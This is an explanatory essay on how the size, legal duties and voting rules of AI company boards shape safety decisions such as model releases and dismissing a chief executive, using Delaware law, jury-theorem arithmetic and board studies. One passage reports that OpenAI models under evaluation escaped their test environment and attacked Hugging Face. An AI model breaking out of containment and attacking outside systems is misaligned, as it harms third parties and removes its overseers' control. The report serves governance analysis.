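# How the Size and Makeup of AI Company Boards Affect Safety Decisions

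## What an AI company's board decides

A board of directors has legal authority over a company, appoints its chief executive and can dismiss them. Most directors have other jobs and meet only a few times a year. At the companies that build the most capable AI systems, this small group can also decide whether to release a model with dangerous abilities to the public. The number of directors, their ties, their knowledge and their voting rules may therefore affect people who aren't shareholders. No published study directly measures how board makeup affects AI safety decisions. The evidence comes from the mathematics of voting, experiments with groups, studies of company, bank and hospital boards, and the short record of the AI companies.

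### How a board works

OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law sets the default rules for their boards. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, a board either manages the company or directs the people who do. Boards of sizable companies nearly always direct, while officers, led by the chief executive, run the business from day to day. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) lists hiring and firing senior managers among the main powers of a start-up's board, along with approving budgets and advising on long-term strategy.

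A board can vote at a meeting only if enough directors attend to make a quorum. The quorum is a majority of all seats unless the company's own rules set another number, which can be as low as a third. A majority of the directors present then decides. On a board of nine, the default quorum is five, and three of those five can bind the company. With the lowest quorum the law allows, three directors can meet and two can decide. A company may also require more than a simple majority, or give some directors more votes than others. Directors can act without a meeting if all of them consent in writing, so one director can force a meeting by refusing.

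Boards hand much of their work to committees. A committee may consist of a single director. It can use nearly all of the board's powers, but it can't change the bylaws (the company's internal rules) or approve matters that shareholders must vote on, such as a merger. Anthropic's safety and risk committee had two members in October 2026, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story carried by KSL.

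The law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, or from experts the company chose with care. Part-time directors could hardly do their jobs without this protection. But it also means a board can legally act on a risk assessment written by the people who want to release the model.

### Who elects and removes directors

In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the board. Under the default rules in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter VII. Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, they vote at an annual meeting, each share carries one vote, and the candidates with the most votes win, even without a majority. Start-ups often differ because venture capital investors ask for board seats in return for investing, as Fan and Nguyen describe.

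A company's certificate of incorporation, its founding document, can also reserve the right to fill certain board seats for the holders of one class of shares. OpenAI and Anthropic both use such shares. OpenAI's nonprofit parent appoints the directors of the for-profit company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, elects a majority of Anthropic's directors.

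Whoever holds a majority of the votes for a board seat can normally remove its director without giving a reason. The main exception is a staggered board, whose directors are split into two or three groups with terms ending in different years. Shareholders can remove these directors early only for cause, unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. With three equal groups, a new majority of shareholders needs two annual elections to replace most of the board.

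Directors of a stock corporation cannot remove one another. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* cites a 2010 case, *Kurtz v. Holbrook*, in which the court struck down a bylaw that would have shrunk the board. Directors can, however, fill empty seats. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 223. Vacancies and newly created directorships* (2012), the default is that a majority of the directors still in office, or a sole remaining director, can fill a vacancy even without a quorum. A director who resigns in protest may therefore let the remaining directors choose the successor. Nonprofits have more flexibility, because a nonprofit's certificate can set a quorum below one third and provide for the organisation to be run quite differently.

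### What directors owe, and to whom

Directors have a legal duty to act for the company's benefit, and what counts as benefit depends on the kind of company. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, the ultimate aim is value for shareholders. A board with that aim can still hold back a dangerous model, since a disaster would hurt shareholders too. But people outside the company can lose far more than shareholders, who can lose only what they invested, and directors have no general duty to take those additional losses into account.

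Directors have a duty to watch for the dangers that matter most to the business. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court considered a case that arose from an outbreak of listeria in Blue Bell Creameries' ice cream. Three people died, and the company recalled all its products (Atkins and Lockwood, *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*, 2019). A shareholder sued the directors for failing to oversee food safety. The company had nominally complied with food regulations, but the court let the claim go forward because the facts alleged suggested that the board had no system of its own for monitoring food safety (Jones Day, *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects*, 2019). The same reasoning might extend to an AI company whose directors never ask about the safety of its models.

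The Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), a type of for-profit company, to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Anthropic's public benefit, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good.

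The duty to balance is hard to enforce because members of the public cannot sue directors for balancing badly. Only shareholders can, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. The blogger jeanne-s (2026) objects that this leaves enforcement to people with strong financial reasons not to enforce. The objection is strongest while a company is private. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected for Anthropic's listing, a 2% stake would be worth $30 billion. After a listing, an advocacy group could meet the requirement by buying $2 million of shares.

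The legal standard would still be generous to directors. A director satisfies the duty if the decision is informed, disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's shares does not by itself stop a director from counting as disinterested. The LTBT's trustees face a stricter test because they must be financially disinterested.

A Delaware court first ruled on the duties of public benefit corporation (PBC) directors on July 29, 2026. The company in the case needed money, and a special committee of independent directors negotiated a deal that would raise two existing investors' combined holdings from about 25% of the shares to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued, and the court dismissed their claims. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*,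 read the ruling as giving informed, disinterested boards significant protection and flexibility. That protection should cover directors who hold back a profitable model for the public's sake as well as directors who weigh the same facts and release it. Anthropic similarly says in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the PBC form permits directors to balance public interests against profit but does not make them accountable to the public.

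A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors serve its mission. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the people the mission is meant to help. For OpenAI's nonprofit these are "all of humanity", in the words of the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI's for-profit arm is a PBC with an unusual extra rule, which the company accepted in the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025). On safety and security issues, its directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. On other decisions, such as pricing, the same directors balance three interests. The rule's effect therefore depends largely on which decisions count as safety decisions, and according to the advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI has not publicly explained how it determines this.

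### Five decisions, and how far a company can undo them

Five kinds of decision matter most for safety. A company can release a model through its own servers, where users send requests but never hold a copy of the model. It can publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, which let anyone with suitable computers run and alter the model. It can withhold a finished model or pause the development of new ones. Its board can also remove the chief executive. The table starts with the decision that is hardest to reverse.

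| Decision | How the company can undo it | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the weights | It cannot: it has no control over the copies | Whatever anyone does with them |
| Releasing through its own servers | Cut off access | Harm already done; what users learned or copied from the answers |
| Removing the chief executive | Reappoint the same person | Lost trust, departures, perhaps a different board |
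| Pausing development | Restart training | Lost time, perhaps a lost lead over rivals |
| Holding back a finished model | Release it later | Delayed benefits and revenue |

Some of the decisions in the table's lower rows have already come up. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, and he was chief executive again by November 22. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was slowing its training of new models, and on August 28 it said that it had restarted its largest training run. In its policy on the risks of its models, Anthropic (2026) keeps the freedom to pause development whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate.

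Reversibility affects how sure a board should be before it approves a release. A board can make two errors: a missed danger, when it releases a model that it should have held back, and a false alarm, when it holds back a model that was safe. Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous, *L* the loss from releasing a dangerous one, *C* the cost of holding back a safe one, and *r* the share of the loss that the company can avert by withdrawing the model in time. Releasing then has an expected loss of *p* × *L* × (1 − *r*), and holding back has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *C*. Holding back is the better choice when

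*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*(1 − *r*)).

Suppose that a missed danger does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm. For published weights *r* is zero, so the board should refuse to release them at any risk above 1%. If withdrawing the model from the company's servers would avert nine tenths of the harm, the limit rises to about 9%. These numbers are only illustrations, and *C* in particular depends on the length of the delay. A week's delay does little harm, but a year's might let a less careful rival release a similar model first, which no later decision would reverse.

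The value of *r* depends on somebody noticing the harm, and the record on that is not encouraging. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had broken out of their test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Not For Private Gain, about 700 AI agents took part, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. The episode also complicates the bottom row of the table, because it showed that a model held back from customers can still do harm while the company runs it. Employees, not directors, made many of the decisions involved, such as how to supervise the tests and when to resume them. A board influences such decisions mainly by settling in advance which ones must be brought to it.

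### Why boards learn slowly from these decisions

Directors of an AI company get far less feedback on their decisions than a loan officer, who makes hundreds a year and finds out which borrowers repaid. Zico Kolter chairs the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board that oversees safety and can halt a release. He testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had slowed a release on many other occasions. Two formal requests are far too few to show whether the committee requests delays at the right times.

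Boards also get feedback on these decisions late, and often not at all. If a board releases a dangerous model, the harm may appear months later, or nobody may trace it back to the model. If the board holds a model back, nobody learns what the public would have done with it, so the board can't tell whether it prevented harm or responded to a false alarm.

Even a long clean record proves little when disasters are rare. If each of one board's releases carries a 2% chance of disaster and each of a worse board's carries 4%, the better board has a 67% chance of a clean record after twenty releases and the worse board has a 44% chance. A clean record should therefore raise an observer's odds that a board is the better one by a factor of only 1.5.

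It helps to judge how a board made a decision separately from how the decision turned out. A board may have decided well if it releases a model after sound tests put the chance of serious harm at one in a thousand, but about one in a thousand such releases will still cause serious harm. Even a board that never asks for the tests will usually avoid serious harm. Judging the process means asking what the directors knew, whether any of them stood to gain, which alternatives they considered and whether anyone could have changed their minds.

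Delaware courts already judge directors largely by how they decide. They presume that directors made a business decision on an informed basis and in good faith, a presumption that Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141* traces to the clause that gives boards their authority. Two of the PBC standard's three conditions also concern how the directors decided, and the third excludes only irrational results. But these are tests for liability, and a board could pass them with mediocre decisions. Process is also hard to see from outside. Not For Private Gain points out that the public does not know when or why the SSC asked for its two delays.

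### What researchers measure instead

Since nobody can score safety decisions directly, the studies that bear on boards use other outcomes.

Company value is the most common measure of how well a board governs. Researchers compare a firm's market value with the value of its assets, or track how the share price moves when the board changes. These figures exist for thousands of firms over decades. They leave out harm to anyone other than investors, so a reckless release that raised profits would count as good governance. They also make it hard to tell cause from effect, because companies in trouble often change their boards.

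Other studies measure whether boards dismiss failing chief executives, usually by how much more likely a dismissal becomes after poor profits or share returns. This is more relevant to safety decisions, because it shows whether directors will act against the person who runs the company. But it doesn't cover the case that worries people most about AI, in which a chief executive succeeds commercially while putting everyone else at risk. By this measure, a board that removed such a person would have made a mistake.

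A bank's shareholders keep the gains from risky lending, while depositors, insurers and taxpayers may bear part of the losses, which tend to come rarely and all at once. AI companies face similar incentives. However, a financial crisis hits many banks together, so a study of hundreds of banks may in effect be a study of one event. Banks also work under supervisors and capital rules that have no close equivalent in AI, and money lost in a bank failure is easier to repay than some harms from AI are to undo.

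Hospital studies use patient deaths as their measure, the outcome a safety-minded board wants to prevent. Deaths are frequent enough to count, and researchers can adjust for how ill the patients were on arrival. But a hospital board affects care indirectly, through budgets, managers and routine quality checks. It can also review last quarter's deaths and change course, whereas an AI company's board cannot undo the release of a model's weights after seeing the results.

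## Voting rules and the chance of a wrong decision

The records of AI company boards are too short to show which voting rules work best, but one can assume how often a single director errs and calculate how often the whole board will err. The results depend on the assumptions, so these calculations are most useful for finding out which assumptions matter.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the founding result in 1785. A group votes between two options, one of which is correct. Every member picks the correct one with the same probability *a*, which is above one half. Members err independently, so one member's mistake makes another's no more likely. For an odd number of members *n*, the chance that the majority is right is

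Σ [*n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!)] × *a*ᵏ × (1 − *a*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*,

where *k* is the number of members who vote correctly. The theorem states that this chance rises with *n* and approaches certainty in very large groups. If each director is right 70% of the time, a majority is right 84% of the time with five directors, 87% with seven and 90% with nine.

The proof in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) shows that the gain from adding two directors comes from close votes, since they can change the outcome only if the existing members split by a single vote. Five directors who are each right 70% of the time reach the wrong decision by one vote in 13.2% of cases. Two new directors with the same accuracy are both right 49% of the time, so they correct 6.5% of all decisions. They reverse a right decision in only 2.8% of cases, because they are rarely both wrong.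 Seven directors are therefore right 3.7 percentage points more often than five. When directors are usually wrong, adding more of them makes the majority less accurate. If each of seven directors is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 29% of the time.

These percentages are averages over all votes, and a narrow majority is much less likely to be right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the chance that a majority is right when it wins by *d* votes as 1/(1 + ((1 − *a*)/*a*)ᵈ), where *a* is each voter's chance of being right. If seven directors are each right 70% of the time, a 7–0 majority is right 99.7% of the time, but a 4–3 majority only 70%, the same as a single director.

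The theorem also applies only when a correct answer exists. One exists for whether a model can help someone build a weapon, which is a question of fact. But directors who agree on every fact may still vote differently on whether the model's benefits justify a given risk, because that is partly a question of values.

### Directors who err together

Independence is the assumption least likely to hold on a board. Directors read the same safety report, hear the same chief executive and often come from similar careers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that common influences can lead people to err together even if they never influence one another, so secret ballots do not ensure independence.

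A standard formula from survey statistics measures how much such overlap costs. Let ρ be the correlation between any two directors' judgments: 0 if their errors are unrelated, 1 if they always err together. The average of *n* such judgments has a variance (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n* times that of a single judgment. The average of *m* independent judgments has a variance 1/*m* times that of a single one. Setting the two equal gives

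*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

If the correlation between directors' judgments (ρ) is 0.3, seven directors provide as much information as 2.5 independent ones, and nine provide as much as 2.6. Adding more directors cannot raise this number above 1/ρ, which is 3.3.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine AI models that judged how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models counted as 2.18 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, that rate would have been about 0.02%. Human annotators were more independent, and Kohli estimated that ten human labels for each item counted as 4.0 to 5.8 independent labels. But annotators usually work alone, and the errors of directors who discuss the same report are probably more correlated. The figure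 of 0.3 for a board is an assumption.

The formula applies to averages, not to votes. Two boards of seven can both have directors who are each right 70% of the time, with errors correlated at 0.3, and still differ in how often the majority is right. On the first board, all seven adopt one shared opinion in 30% of cases and judge independently in the rest, and the majority is right 82% of the time. On the second, cases range smoothly from ones that nearly every director gets right to ones that nearly every director gets wrong (a beta distribution), and the majority is right only 75% of the time. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) makes the related point that no single correlation describes a whole group, so no level of correlation is safe for every group.

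An influential chief executive can make a board's judgment much worse while raising the correlation between directors only slightly. Suppose each of seven directors adopts the chief executive's opinion with a probability of two sevenths and otherwise judges independently, and that the chief executive and the directors are each right 70% of the time. The correlation between any two directors is only 0.08, which by the formula is equivalent to 4.7 independent judgments. The majority is right 82% of the time overall. But when the chief executive is wrong, which is when the company most needs the board, each director is right only half the time, and the majority is therefore also right only half the time.

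Misleading evidence limits how often a board can be right, however many directors it has. The Encyclopedia describes a version of the theorem by Dietrich and Spiekermann in which directors err independently given the evidence, but the evidence may mislead them. Suppose each director is right 75% of the time when the safety report is sound and 25% of the time when it misleads, and that one report in ten misleads. A board of seven then reaches the right answer 84% of the time, and adding directors cannot raise that above 90%. To do better, the board needs a second source of evidence, such as an outside evaluator.

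Discussion makes directors' errors more alike, but it can still improve a board's decisions because it spreads what each director knows. If it raised the accuracy of each of seven directors from 70% to 80% but made all seven share one opinion in 30% of cases, the majority would be right 92% of the time, compared with 87% if they voted independently without discussion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says that deliberation usually improves judgments, although it can also spread errors.

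### A release decision with seven directors

The jury theorem is poorly suited to safety decisions because it treats approving an unsafe model and rejecting a safe one alike. A more useful calculation uses separate director error rates for safe and unsafe models, and assigns different weights to the two errors.

In this example, seven directors judge independently, and each objects to an unsafe model with a probability of 0.7 and to a safe one with a probability of 0.2. We assume that 5% of the models that reach the board are unsafe and that a missed danger does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm. The table below shows the results per 1,000 models at different voting thresholds. The last column gives the average harm per model, counting one false alarm as 1.

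| Objections needed to block | Unsafe models released, out of 50 | Safe models held back, out of 950 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four (simple majority) | 6.3 | 32 | 0.66 |
| Three | 1.4 | 141 | 0.28 |
| Two | 0.2 | 402 | 0.42 |
| One | 0.01 | 751 | 0.75 |

Three objections is the best threshold. Its expected loss is less than half that of a simple majority. It also reduces the loss more than enlarging the board would, since nine directors voting by simple majority would have an expected loss of 0.51. Holding back every model would have an expected loss of 0.95, so a simple majority is only moderately better than releasing nothing. One director deciding alone would do much worse than releasing nothing, with an expected loss of 1.69.

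The odds that the model is unsafe start at 1 to 19. Each objection multiplies them by 0.7/0.2, or 3.5, and each approval multiplies them by 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. The chance that the model is unsafe is therefore 4.3% after three objections and four approvals, and 0.5% after two objections and five approvals. If approving an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as refusing a safe one, the board should refuse any risk above 1/101, or about 1%, so it should refuse the model when three of the seven members object but not when only two do.

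Releasing a dangerous model is assumed to be so much worse than blocking a safe one that the board should block any model it knows nothing about, even though the risk is only 5%. The directors should release a model only if their votes lower that risk enough, and four approvals against three objections lower it only to 4.3%, which is still too high.

Correlated judgments raise the expected loss but don't change the best threshold much. If all seven directors share one opinion in 30% of cases, three objections is still the best threshold, but the expected loss rises from 0.28 to 0.71. Under a simple majority, the loss rises to 0.97, slightly more than the loss from holding back everything. Most of the added loss comes from cases in which every director makes the same mistake, which no threshold can correct.

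### What moves the best threshold

The best threshold depends heavily on the ratio of the harm from a missed danger to the harm from a false alarm. With these directors, a simple majority is best when that ratio is between 2.4 and 22. Above 22, three objections should be enough to block a release up to a ratio of about 209, two up to about 1,950, and one up to about 18,200. At higher ratios the board should release nothing, because even seven approvals would leave the risk too high.

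The best voting rule also depends on whether a model can be withdrawn after release. If withdrawal would avert nine tenths of the harm, the cost ratio falls from 100 to 10 and a simple majority is best. The ratio stays at 100 for published weights because they cannot be withdrawn, so a board could reasonably use different thresholds for the two kinds of release.

The table below changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

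| Change to the example | Best threshold | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | Three | 0.28 |
| Directors object to 90% of unsafe models | Four | 0.05 |
| Directors object to 50% of unsafe models | Two | 0.71 |
| Directors object to 10% of safe models | Two | 0.16 |
| 1% of models are unsafe | Four | 0.16 |
| 20% of models are unsafe | Two | 0.41 |
| Directors voice only half of their objections | One | 0.74 |

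A board can decide by simple majority if its directors rarely overlook a danger, but it needs to let fewer objections block a release if they often do. The last row, where directors keep half of their doubts to themselves out of politeness or deference, may matter most in practice. A single objection from such a board is strong enough evidence to block a release, though the same rule might be too cautious if directors voiced all their doubts.

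All these results follow from one rule. Let *d* be the chance that a director objects to an unsafe model, *f* the chance that a director objects to a safe one, *u* the share of models that are unsafe and *R* the cost ratio. The board should block a release when the number of objections exceeds

[ln((1 − *u*)/(*uR*)) + *n* ln((1 − *f*)/(1 − *d*))] / ln(*d*(1 − *f*)/(*f*(1 − *d*))).

In the original example this comes to 2.33, so three objections suffice. The same formula gives two objections on a board of five and four on a board of nine. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (1997) derived the general rule for members whose skill depends on which of the two options is correct, in *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations*. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz had made similar comparisons between organisations in the 1980s. Requiring every reviewer to approve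 a project lets through fewer bad projects, but also fewer good ones, than allowing any single reviewer to approve it. Committees that require more than one approval, but not all, fall in between.

Delaware law allows a company to require more than a simple majority, so a company with seven directors can let any three of them block a model by requiring five approvals. Under this rule, a director's absence has the same effect as an objection. If the rule instead requires three objections to block a model, an absence has the same effect as an approval, and two missing directors can let through a model that a full board would have stopped.

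### Giving skilled directors more weight

Equal votes are best only when directors are equally skilled. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1984) proved that a group with independent members is most likely to decide correctly if it weights each vote by ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)), where *a* is the member's probability of being right. A director who is right 90% of the time should have 2.6 times the weight of one who is right 70% of the time, and 5.4 times the weight of one who is right 60%. A 90% director should therefore outvote five 60% directors who vote the other way, but not six.

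Differences in skill also mean that a larger group is not always more accurate. Three directors who are each right 80% of the time reach a correct majority 90% of the time. Adding two directors who are each right 70% of the time would raise that to 91%, but adding two who are each right 60% of the time would lower it to 87%. *Are Two Better than One?* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 2017) gives a sufficient condition for two new members to help, which is that their ideal weights add up to more than the ideal weight of any existing member.

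Weighting votes by skill requires someone to measure each director's skill. AI boards have records far too short for that, and directors would have an obvious interest in the result. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002), in *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?*, point out that a group that fixes its rules before choosing its members will probably give everyone an equal vote. Most boards fix their rules first. Directors can still approximate skill-based weights informally by deferring to the colleague who knows most about a subject, but the board then adopts that colleague's errors.

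### Voting against one's own judgment

The calculations so far assume that directors vote for what they privately believe, but a director who wants only the right outcome may have reason to vote differently. A vote matters only when the other votes leave the decision open, so the director should consider what would probably be true in that situation.

If one objection blocks a release, a director's vote matters only when the other six have all approved. If those six voted honestly, the chance that the model is unsafe is about 0.05%, even taking into account the director's own worry. That is far below the 1% limit, so the director should approve a model that worries them. But if every director reasoned this way, nobody would object, and the six approvals would no longer be evidence that the model is safe.

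In equilibrium, a worried director objects about two thirds of the time. The board then releases 1.2% of unsafe models, compared with 0.02% if everyone voted honestly. The expected loss still falls from 0.75 to 0.66, because the directors are partly correcting a rule that blocks too many releases. But the veto protects the public less well than it appears to, and adding directors does not fix this. As the board grows, the share of unsafe models it releases approaches 1.7% rather than zero. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proved the equivalent result for juries in 1998. If conviction requires a unanimous vote, strategic jurors will convict some innocent defendants however large the jury is.

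The right threshold removes this problem. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich proved that, among rules that count every vote equally, honest voting is rational only under the rule that would be best if everyone voted honestly. In the example, with a threshold of three objections, a director's vote matters only when exactly two of the other six object. If the director is also worried, the risk is 4.3% and they should object; if not, the risk is 0.5% and they should approve.

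Real directors may not reason like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three reasons for doubt: people may be unable or unwilling to do the reasoning, discussion before the vote makes strategic voting less likely, and many people want to vote honestly. The third reason is weaker on a board of seven than in a large electorate, where a single vote almost never decides the outcome. Still, directors usually talk before they vote and have to defend their votes afterwards, so elaborate strategic voting is probably rare. A simpler version seems more plausible, in which a worried director stays quiet because six capable colleagues see no problem.

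Unanimity can also be a warning sign because it may mean that an outside power controls the voters. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* analyses a rule of the Sanhedrin, the high court of Talmudic law, under which a defendant went free if every judge voted to convict. Dewan assumes that an outside power sometimes controls the court and that a controlled court always convicts unanimously, so a single dissenting vote shows that the judges were free of outside control.

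Dewan's reasoning also applies to a board whose management wants a release. In the seven-director example, suppose there is a 1% chance that the board is captured and would approve anything. A 7–0 approval then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 21, and a 6–1 approval multiplies them by 103. The 6–1 vote is stronger evidence of safety when the chance of capture exceeds about 0.2%. This holds only if captured boards vote unanimously, and whoever controls a board could arrange for one harmless dissent.

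### The unilateralist's curse

Giving every director a veto creates another problem, even when nobody votes strategically. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several people who can each take an action that affects everyone. All of them want what is best for everyone, but each misjudges the action's value by some random amount. If any of them can act alone, the most optimistic person decides whether the action is taken. If each wrongly favours a harmful action with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of *N* people takes it is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ. In the paper's main example, the action is moderately harmful and each person has about a 16% chance of thinking it beneficial, so with four people the chance that somebody acts is about 50%.

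Giving each director a veto creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic director decides. In the release example, each of the seven directors wrongly objects to a safe model 20% of the time. If one objection blocks a release, the board holds back 1 − 0.8⁷, or 79%, of safe models, even though no director is unreasonable.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People can pool their information, or act only when their own estimate exceeds a higher threshold, which in one example roughly doubles between groups of two and groups of four. They can also take a majority vote, which in the model comes close to the result they would achieve if they knew the action's true value. A majority vote removes the bias towards optimists or pessimists, but a board should want some bias when one kind of error would do far more harm than the other. Letting three objections out of seven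 block an action creates a moderate bias, while letting a single objection block it creates far too much unless directors often keep their doubts to themselves.

An online reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, objects that lone actors have often turned out to be right historically, and stresses that Bostrom and colleagues concede this in the original paper. They suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that if other pressures already discourage people from acting alone, the curse may bring the amount of unilateral action closer to the right level. That second point favours the lone objector on a board where colleagues frown on dissent, and the objection deserves extra weight.

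### Why dismissals may need a higher bar

An easy veto suits decisions about releasing a model because a veto keeps things as they are, and the company can resubmit a wrongly blocked model with better evidence. A dismissal changes the company at once and is harder to undo.

Wrongly keeping a chief executive and wrongly dismissing one are also likely to be closer in the harm they do. Suppose directors judge chief executives as well as they judge models in the example, and 5% of chief executives should be dismissed. If wrongly keeping one does five times as much harm as wrongly dismissing one, the best threshold for dismissal is four votes out of seven. If the two mistakes do equal harm, the best threshold is five.

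A board can vote on its chief executive as often as it likes, which strengthens the case for a higher threshold. If three votes were enough for dismissal, a good chief executive would face a 15% risk of dismissal at each vote and a 47% risk over four votes. If five votes were needed, the four-vote risk would fall to 2%, and a bad chief executive would survive all four votes only 1.6% of the time. These figures are calculated as if each vote were independent, which makes the higher threshold look better than it is, because directors who misjudge a chief executive once will often do so again.

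Repeated votes weaken a release veto in the same way. With a threshold of three, an unsafe model has a 2.9% chance of passing one vote. If management could resubmit the model unchanged and the directors judged it afresh each time, it would have an 11% chance of passing at least one of four votes. A company can guard against this by requiring new evidence before a second vote.

The two thresholds differ because the two kinds of wrong decision do different amounts of harm, but in some situations the harms are similar. If directors believe that the chief executive will release a catastrophic model whatever the board decides, keeping that person could do as much harm as missing a danger, and a low threshold for dismissal would make sense. However, it would also make it easy for a small faction with other aims to remove the chief executive. Blocking the release directly avoids that risk, as long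 as the company's staff obey the board.

### The value of waiting

A board deciding whether to release a model can usually wait and learn more, and this option is worth most when a release cannot be undone. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the general argument in 1974, using the example of building on natural land. An owner who preserves the land can still develop it later, but cannot reverse the development. If better information may arrive, preserving the land therefore has an extra value that a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out, even for an owner who is indifferent to risk.

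The seven-director example can include this choice. Suppose the board can delay a release at a tenth of the cost of a false alarm and commission a further test. The test catches 95% of unsafe models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, and its errors are unrelated to the directors'. After two objections, releasing at once has an expected loss of 0.48 and holding the model back for good has one of 1.00. Waiting for the test, and releasing the model only if it passes, has an expected loss of 0.17. The best rule now has three outcomes:

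- After no objections or one, release the model.
- After two or three, delay the release and run the test.
- After four or more, hold the model back.

This rule halves the board's expected loss, from 0.28 to 0.14. Waiting does not help after four objections, because a model that passed the test would still have a 2.1% chance of being unsafe, and the board would refuse to release it. A delay helps in this way only if the board might learn something that would change its decision.

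The board also has to be able to get the evidence it is waiting for without releasing the model. Some dangers appear only when many people use a system, so a board that waits for evidence of them before approving a release could wait indefinitely. Releasing the model to a small group of users through the company's own servers can provide some of that evidence while the company can still withdraw the model.

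## What changes as a board grows

Larger boards do better under the jury theorem partly because it assumes that a director judges as well on a board of fifteen as on a board of five. But directors may prepare less, speak less and defer more as a board grows. Adding a member helps only if the knowledge they bring outweighs these effects.

### What new directors add and what they cost

A board advises and monitors the chief executive, and it needs information to do both. Guest (2009), in *The Impact of Board Size on Firm Performance*, describes greater collective information as the advantage of a large board. New directors also share the work. A board of five that wants three-member committees for audit, pay and safety has nine places to fill, and only four people to fill them if the chief executive is a director but sits on no committees.

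But each director on a larger board has less time to speak. If a two-hour discussion is divided equally, each director gets 24 minutes on a board of five and eight minutes on a board of fifteen, less any time management spends presenting. Meetings also become harder to arrange. In 1992, the lawyer Martin Lipton and the business scholar Jay Lorsch made an influential case for small boards in *A Modest Proposal for Improved Corporate Governance*. By Guest's account, they argued that directors on a large board are less likely to share a purpose, communicate clearly and reach a consensus that builds on their different views.

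They also expected directors to make less effort on larger boards. A director who skips a long safety report saves a weekend of reading, while the whole board shares the consequences of a worse decision. Each director's vote is also less likely to decide the outcome. If directors are each right 70% of the time and judge independently, one director's vote decides a majority vote 26% of the time on a board of five, 14% on a board of nine and 6% on a board of fifteen.

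A larger board can lose its advantage if each director becomes slightly less careful. If each director's accuracy falls from 70% to 65.5% as a board grows from five members to nine, the larger board does no better than the smaller one. A board of fifteen does no better than the board of five if accuracy falls to 62%. When directors' errors are correlated, extra members add less, so an even smaller drop in accuracy cancels the benefit of adding them.

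In 1993 the economist Michael Jensen wrote that boards of more than seven or eight are "less likely to function effectively and are easier for the CEO to control" (quoted in Bennedsen, Kongsted and Nielsen's 2006 paper, *The Causal Effect of Board Size*). He thought that directors discuss managers' performance less candidly in a large group. A director who wants to oppose the chief executive also needs more allies to form a majority, seven on a board of fifteen but only two on a board of five. The chief executive doesn't have this problem because he or she already talks to every director. But a large board is also harder for an outside faction to take over, because the faction needs to win more seats or votes.

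Jensen preferred seven or eight directors, and Lipton and Lorsch preferred eight or nine. These numbers came from experience and argument, and economists soon began testing them on company data.

### Small boards and company results

Most of these studies measure success by return on assets, which is a year's profit as a share of the company's assets, or by Tobin's Q, which is roughly the company's market value divided by the value of its assets. A high Q means investors expect the company to earn more from its assets than those assets cost.

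*Higher market valuation of companies with a small board of directors* (Yermack, 1996) studied 452 large US industrial companies between 1984 and 1991 and found a lower Q where boards were larger. The result held when Yermack controlled for company size, industry, growth opportunities and insider share ownership, and when he compared each company with itself over time. An earlier version, *The Superior Performance of Companies with Small Boards of Directors* (Yermack, 1994), used 792 companies and found that value fell with board size between four and ten directors, then levelled off. If the relation were causal, a company would lose more value by expanding its board from five to nine directors than from eleven to fifteen.

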